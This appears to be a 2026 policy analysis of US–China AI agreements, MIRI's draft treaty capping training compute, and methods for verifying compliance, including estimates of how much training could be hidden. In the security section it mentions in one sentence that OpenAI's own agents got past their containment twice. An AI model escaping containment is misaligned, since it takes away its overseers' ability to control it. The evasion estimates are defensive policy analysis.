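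Bessent's answer is for America to produce more open models. That could win over some of those customers, but it would give Chinese developers each improvement on the day of release. It would also make a later pause harder, because people could keep modifying the published weights on their own computers.

### What the two governments have agreed

Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip export controls out of the talks. Trump and Xi agreed to the system at their summit that week.

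The United States and China set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both commitments appear in the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and in the seventh item of Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list calls it AI.

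The channel could be useful in a crisis. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing might suspect the US government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

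US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue did not include a commitment to slow AI development.

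Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, and that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". It listed no new commitment on AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but did not say what they were.

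The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. President Biden and Xi had made a narrower but firmer statement in November 2024, when both governments put in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

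| Subject | Form | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September | In writing, from both governments | Whether it will lead to any limits |
| Incident channel, September | In writing, from both governments | Which incidents count, and what each side must disclose |
| Exchange of testing methods, November | Bessent's speech | What each side would share |
| "Minimum guardrails", November | Press report | What the guardrails are |
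| Humans in military decisions, November | Bessent's interview | Which decisions it covers, and how anyone would check |

### MIRI's draft agreement

The measures above would not stop any training runs, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop most large ones. It is a full treaty text with definitions and commentary. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which the paper says could take decades.

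| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval, monitoring and approved methods |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Holding AI chips in one cluster | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Allowed only in a monitored facility |
| Research that advances frontier AI or weakens verification | Any size | Restricted |

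The 10^24 ceiling is a hundredth of the threshold in the three state laws. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the ceiling would allow. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a bigger successor.

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, it relies on a test that nobody can run safely. The draft avoids this problem by assuming that any unauthorised AI development above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to prove the amount of compute, not its purpose.

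Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the cluster rule would affect very few individuals. Two clusters in different buildings count as one if a fast connection links them or if they work on the same job.

The restrictions on research are the most unusual part of the proposed agreement. They are meant to slow the discovery of better algorithms, which would weaken any compute cap by letting developers do more with the same chips. At the pace Scher and colleagues assume, a single chip could do within three years what takes 16 today. Without the restrictions, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the paper considers both impractical and wrong. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

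The paper admits that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". It compares the restrictions to those on nuclear research, which have a mixed record in the United States. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. AI researchers, who are far more numerous than bomb designers were, would probably bring free-speech challenges too.

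### Who would run and enforce it

The United States and China would be the first two members of an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. Each could also veto the decisions of a technical body under the council. Since the council approves surprise inspections, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. That would be a serious weakness, although each country could still monitor the other with satellites and spies, and a refusal would be a warning sign.

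Countries that joined could use AI chips under supervision. Members would try to deny advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. If a country still pursued superintelligence, members could start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work, which seems to allow sabotage or military force. Such threats might deter a small country, but they are much less credible against the United States or China because both have nuclear weapons. If either broke the agreement, the most likely penalty would be that the other resumed its own development.

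Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter controls as political support grows. The September incident channel would fit the first stage, but it demands far less of governments than admitting foreign inspectors to data centres.

### The costs its authors concede

The paper acknowledges that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and ending the American lead. Inspectors might leak secrets. Governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, although the paper argues that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. Companies that have borrowed heavily to build data centres would probably fight the plan even if their chief executives feared the technology.

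The draft would also leave the world's AI chips intact, so a country that broke the agreement openly could quickly start a large training run. If members instead destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the existing uses of AI. Scher and colleagues say their draft may not strike the best balance.

The paper, published in November 2025, described the draft as technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. But it said limits on training would not be enough once a model existed that could cause a catastrophe, or largely automate AI research, just by running. Governments would then also have to control how people used existing models. Astra's hacking ability and Claude's share of the coding at Anthropic suggest that developers are now getting close to such a model. An updated draft would probably need these controls,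 and inspectors would have to look at far more of what ordinary customers do.

### How inspectors could check

Inspectors would first count the chips. New chips are easier to count because few factories make them, and governments could compare the factories' records with buyers' declarations. For the millions already sold, Scher and colleagues propose compulsory reporting, backed by purchase records and intelligence work. Much of this could begin now, but the count would contain errors. If a country had the equivalent of a million H100s and inspectors found 99% of them, the equivalent of 10,000 would be missing.

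A second way to check compliance is to monitor data centres and their power use. The biggest data centres are already hard to hide, and electricity records can show which sites use more power than their owners declare. Small data centres are harder to detect because they may look like any other warehouse or factory.

Next, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing. Training one model on thousands of chips usually requires the chips to exchange data constantly, while chips running separate copies of a small model can answer customers with almost no communication between copies. An on-site inspector could therefore examine the cables and limit the connections between groups of chips. This method is crude and would also interfere with some large models that legitimately need many chips to answer one question.

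Yonadav Shavit proposed a more precise method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The owner gives inspectors a record of the training run that is supposed to have produced those weights.
3. Inspectors repeat small, randomly chosen parts of the run on computers they trust.
4. They check that the results match the fingerprints.

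Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If an owner misused 1% of its declared chips and inspectors checked 300 at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one misused chip (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). But random checks can't find chips that the owner never declared.

Shavit's method would need secure software on the chips and a way to repeat the training without revealing trade secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) found that governments could eventually combine security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and checks that rely on staff. But Scher and colleagues say that remote checks are still at an early stage and that a chip's owner could refuse to update its software. They would therefore begin with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips. An agreement in 2027 would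 have to rely on inspectors for some years.

Finally, inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, since insiders can reveal what satellites miss. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995, Iraq gave UN inspectors a large collection of documents about weapons programmes it had hidden. The paper estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, so governments could keep track of many of them.

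An engineer in China who spoke to foreign inspectors might go to prison for spying, and an American with a security clearance could also face charges. A serious inspection programme would need private interviews, legal immunity and perhaps asylum for the engineer's family. The Chinese government would find these terms very hard to accept.

### How much could stay hidden

The earlier assumptions about the H100 give a rough idea of what a secret project could do.

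| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kW | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 29 days | 8 years |
| 8,000 | 11 MW | 4 days | 1 year |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | 29 days |

A site with 100,000 chips would be very hard to hide from a hostile intelligence agency, since it would use as much power as a small city, but one with 8,000 might pass for an ordinary data centre or factory. Eight thousand chips is about 6% of the middle estimate for the number smuggled into China in 2024, and could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. A state could therefore plausibly hide a run a hundred times the size of the draft's ceiling, if it kept the staff quiet.

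A violator could also spread its chips across many sites. Twenty sites with 16 chips each could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 90 days if they worked together perfectly. Slow connections between the sites would delay the training but not prevent it. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model of 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents, using roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft agreement would treat 20 linked sites as one illegal cluster, but inspectors would have to discover that they were linked.

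These figures are somewhat less alarming than they look, because the largest companies had already gone beyond 10^26 FLOP by 2026. A hidden run of that size might only produce a model comparable to those people were already using. It would be more dangerous if the cheats had also made secret advances in algorithms or started from a powerful model whose weights were already public. Verification could probably prevent a full-speed secret race, but it could not rule out all cheating.

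### A missile treaty as a precedent

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a useful comparison because two hostile powers accepted intrusive inspections under it. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, six years after talks began. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

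Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and bases, and inspectors checked the lists in person. They watched the missiles being destroyed and could visit declared sites at short notice. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Magna, Utah.

The factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, part of which closely resembled a stage of the banned SS-20. The Americans X-rayed containers leaving the factory, which let them tell the missiles apart without seeing every detail of the design. Inspectors at a data centre would similarly have to distinguish a permitted computing job from a banned one while the owner protected its secrets.

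An agreement on missiles is much easier to verify than one on AI. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a few thousand missiles that belonged to their militaries, whereas under an AI agreement companies would keep millions of chips and use them every day. A model's weights fit on a few hard drives, and someone can copy them without anything going missing. A country also has to test a new missile in flight, where its rivals can track it, but a training run produces nothing comparable for them to track.

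The treaty's end is less encouraging. Regular inspections stopped in 2001, after the agreed 13 years. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the same kind of missile. The military balance changed little in the five years between the accusation and the withdrawal, but a few months of undetected cheating could matter much more if AI were improving itself.

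Scher and colleagues modeled parts of their text on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. That treaty has far more members, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement on superintelligence could not survive even one such failure.

### Amodei's alternative

Amodei wants democracies to slow down first, while chip controls and better security hold China back. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a full pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and that he warns against the United States delaying alone. He therefore accepts part of Bessent's objection, and his plan would use the American lead to give companies time to work on safety.

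A simple model shows how much time that might be. Let L be the American lead in months. Let s be the speed of American progress after the slowdown and c the speed of Chinese progress, both as fractions of the earlier American speed. If c is greater than s, the total delay to the American frontier by the time China catches up is

L × (1 − s) / (c − s).

If China continues at the earlier American speed, c is 1 and the delay is L, the length of the American lead. This is true whether the Americans stop completely or slow down a little. A seven-month lead gives a delay of seven months, which is less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

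The time the United States could gain by slowing down depends on how much it holds China back. If American companies went at half speed, the United States would have to keep Chinese progress to about 80% of the earlier American speed to gain a year, and to about 65% to gain two. If it also wanted to finish with three months of its lead left, the one-year gain would shrink to under seven months. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why Amodei combines pacing with strict chip controls. Without new American models to distil, China might slow further.

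Security matters at least as much, because stealing the weights of the best American model could erase most of the lead in a day. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) judged that no company could yet reliably protect its weights against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from governments. Developers would have to improve their security quickly. OpenAI's own agents got past its containment twice in 2026, and a foreign intelligence service would likely be harder to stop.

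Amodei's plan could begin sooner than MIRI's because its first steps don't need Chinese consent. It is also much less ambitious and would not provide enough time if alignment took a decade. Amodei leaves negotiations with China to his third step, but the first two could make them harder. BigGo Finance reported that Washington tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen summit, and Beijing has already denounced the chip measures in the defence bill.

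The United States could instead use chips to bargain, by tightening controls now and offering to relax them in return for inspections later. MIRI's draft would let a country that accepts inspections keep using advanced chips, while Amodei's plan would deny China the best ones during the slowdown. An offer to relax controls will lose value as China learns to make its own chips. Those chips will also be harder for inspectors to count because they will not appear in TSMC's records.
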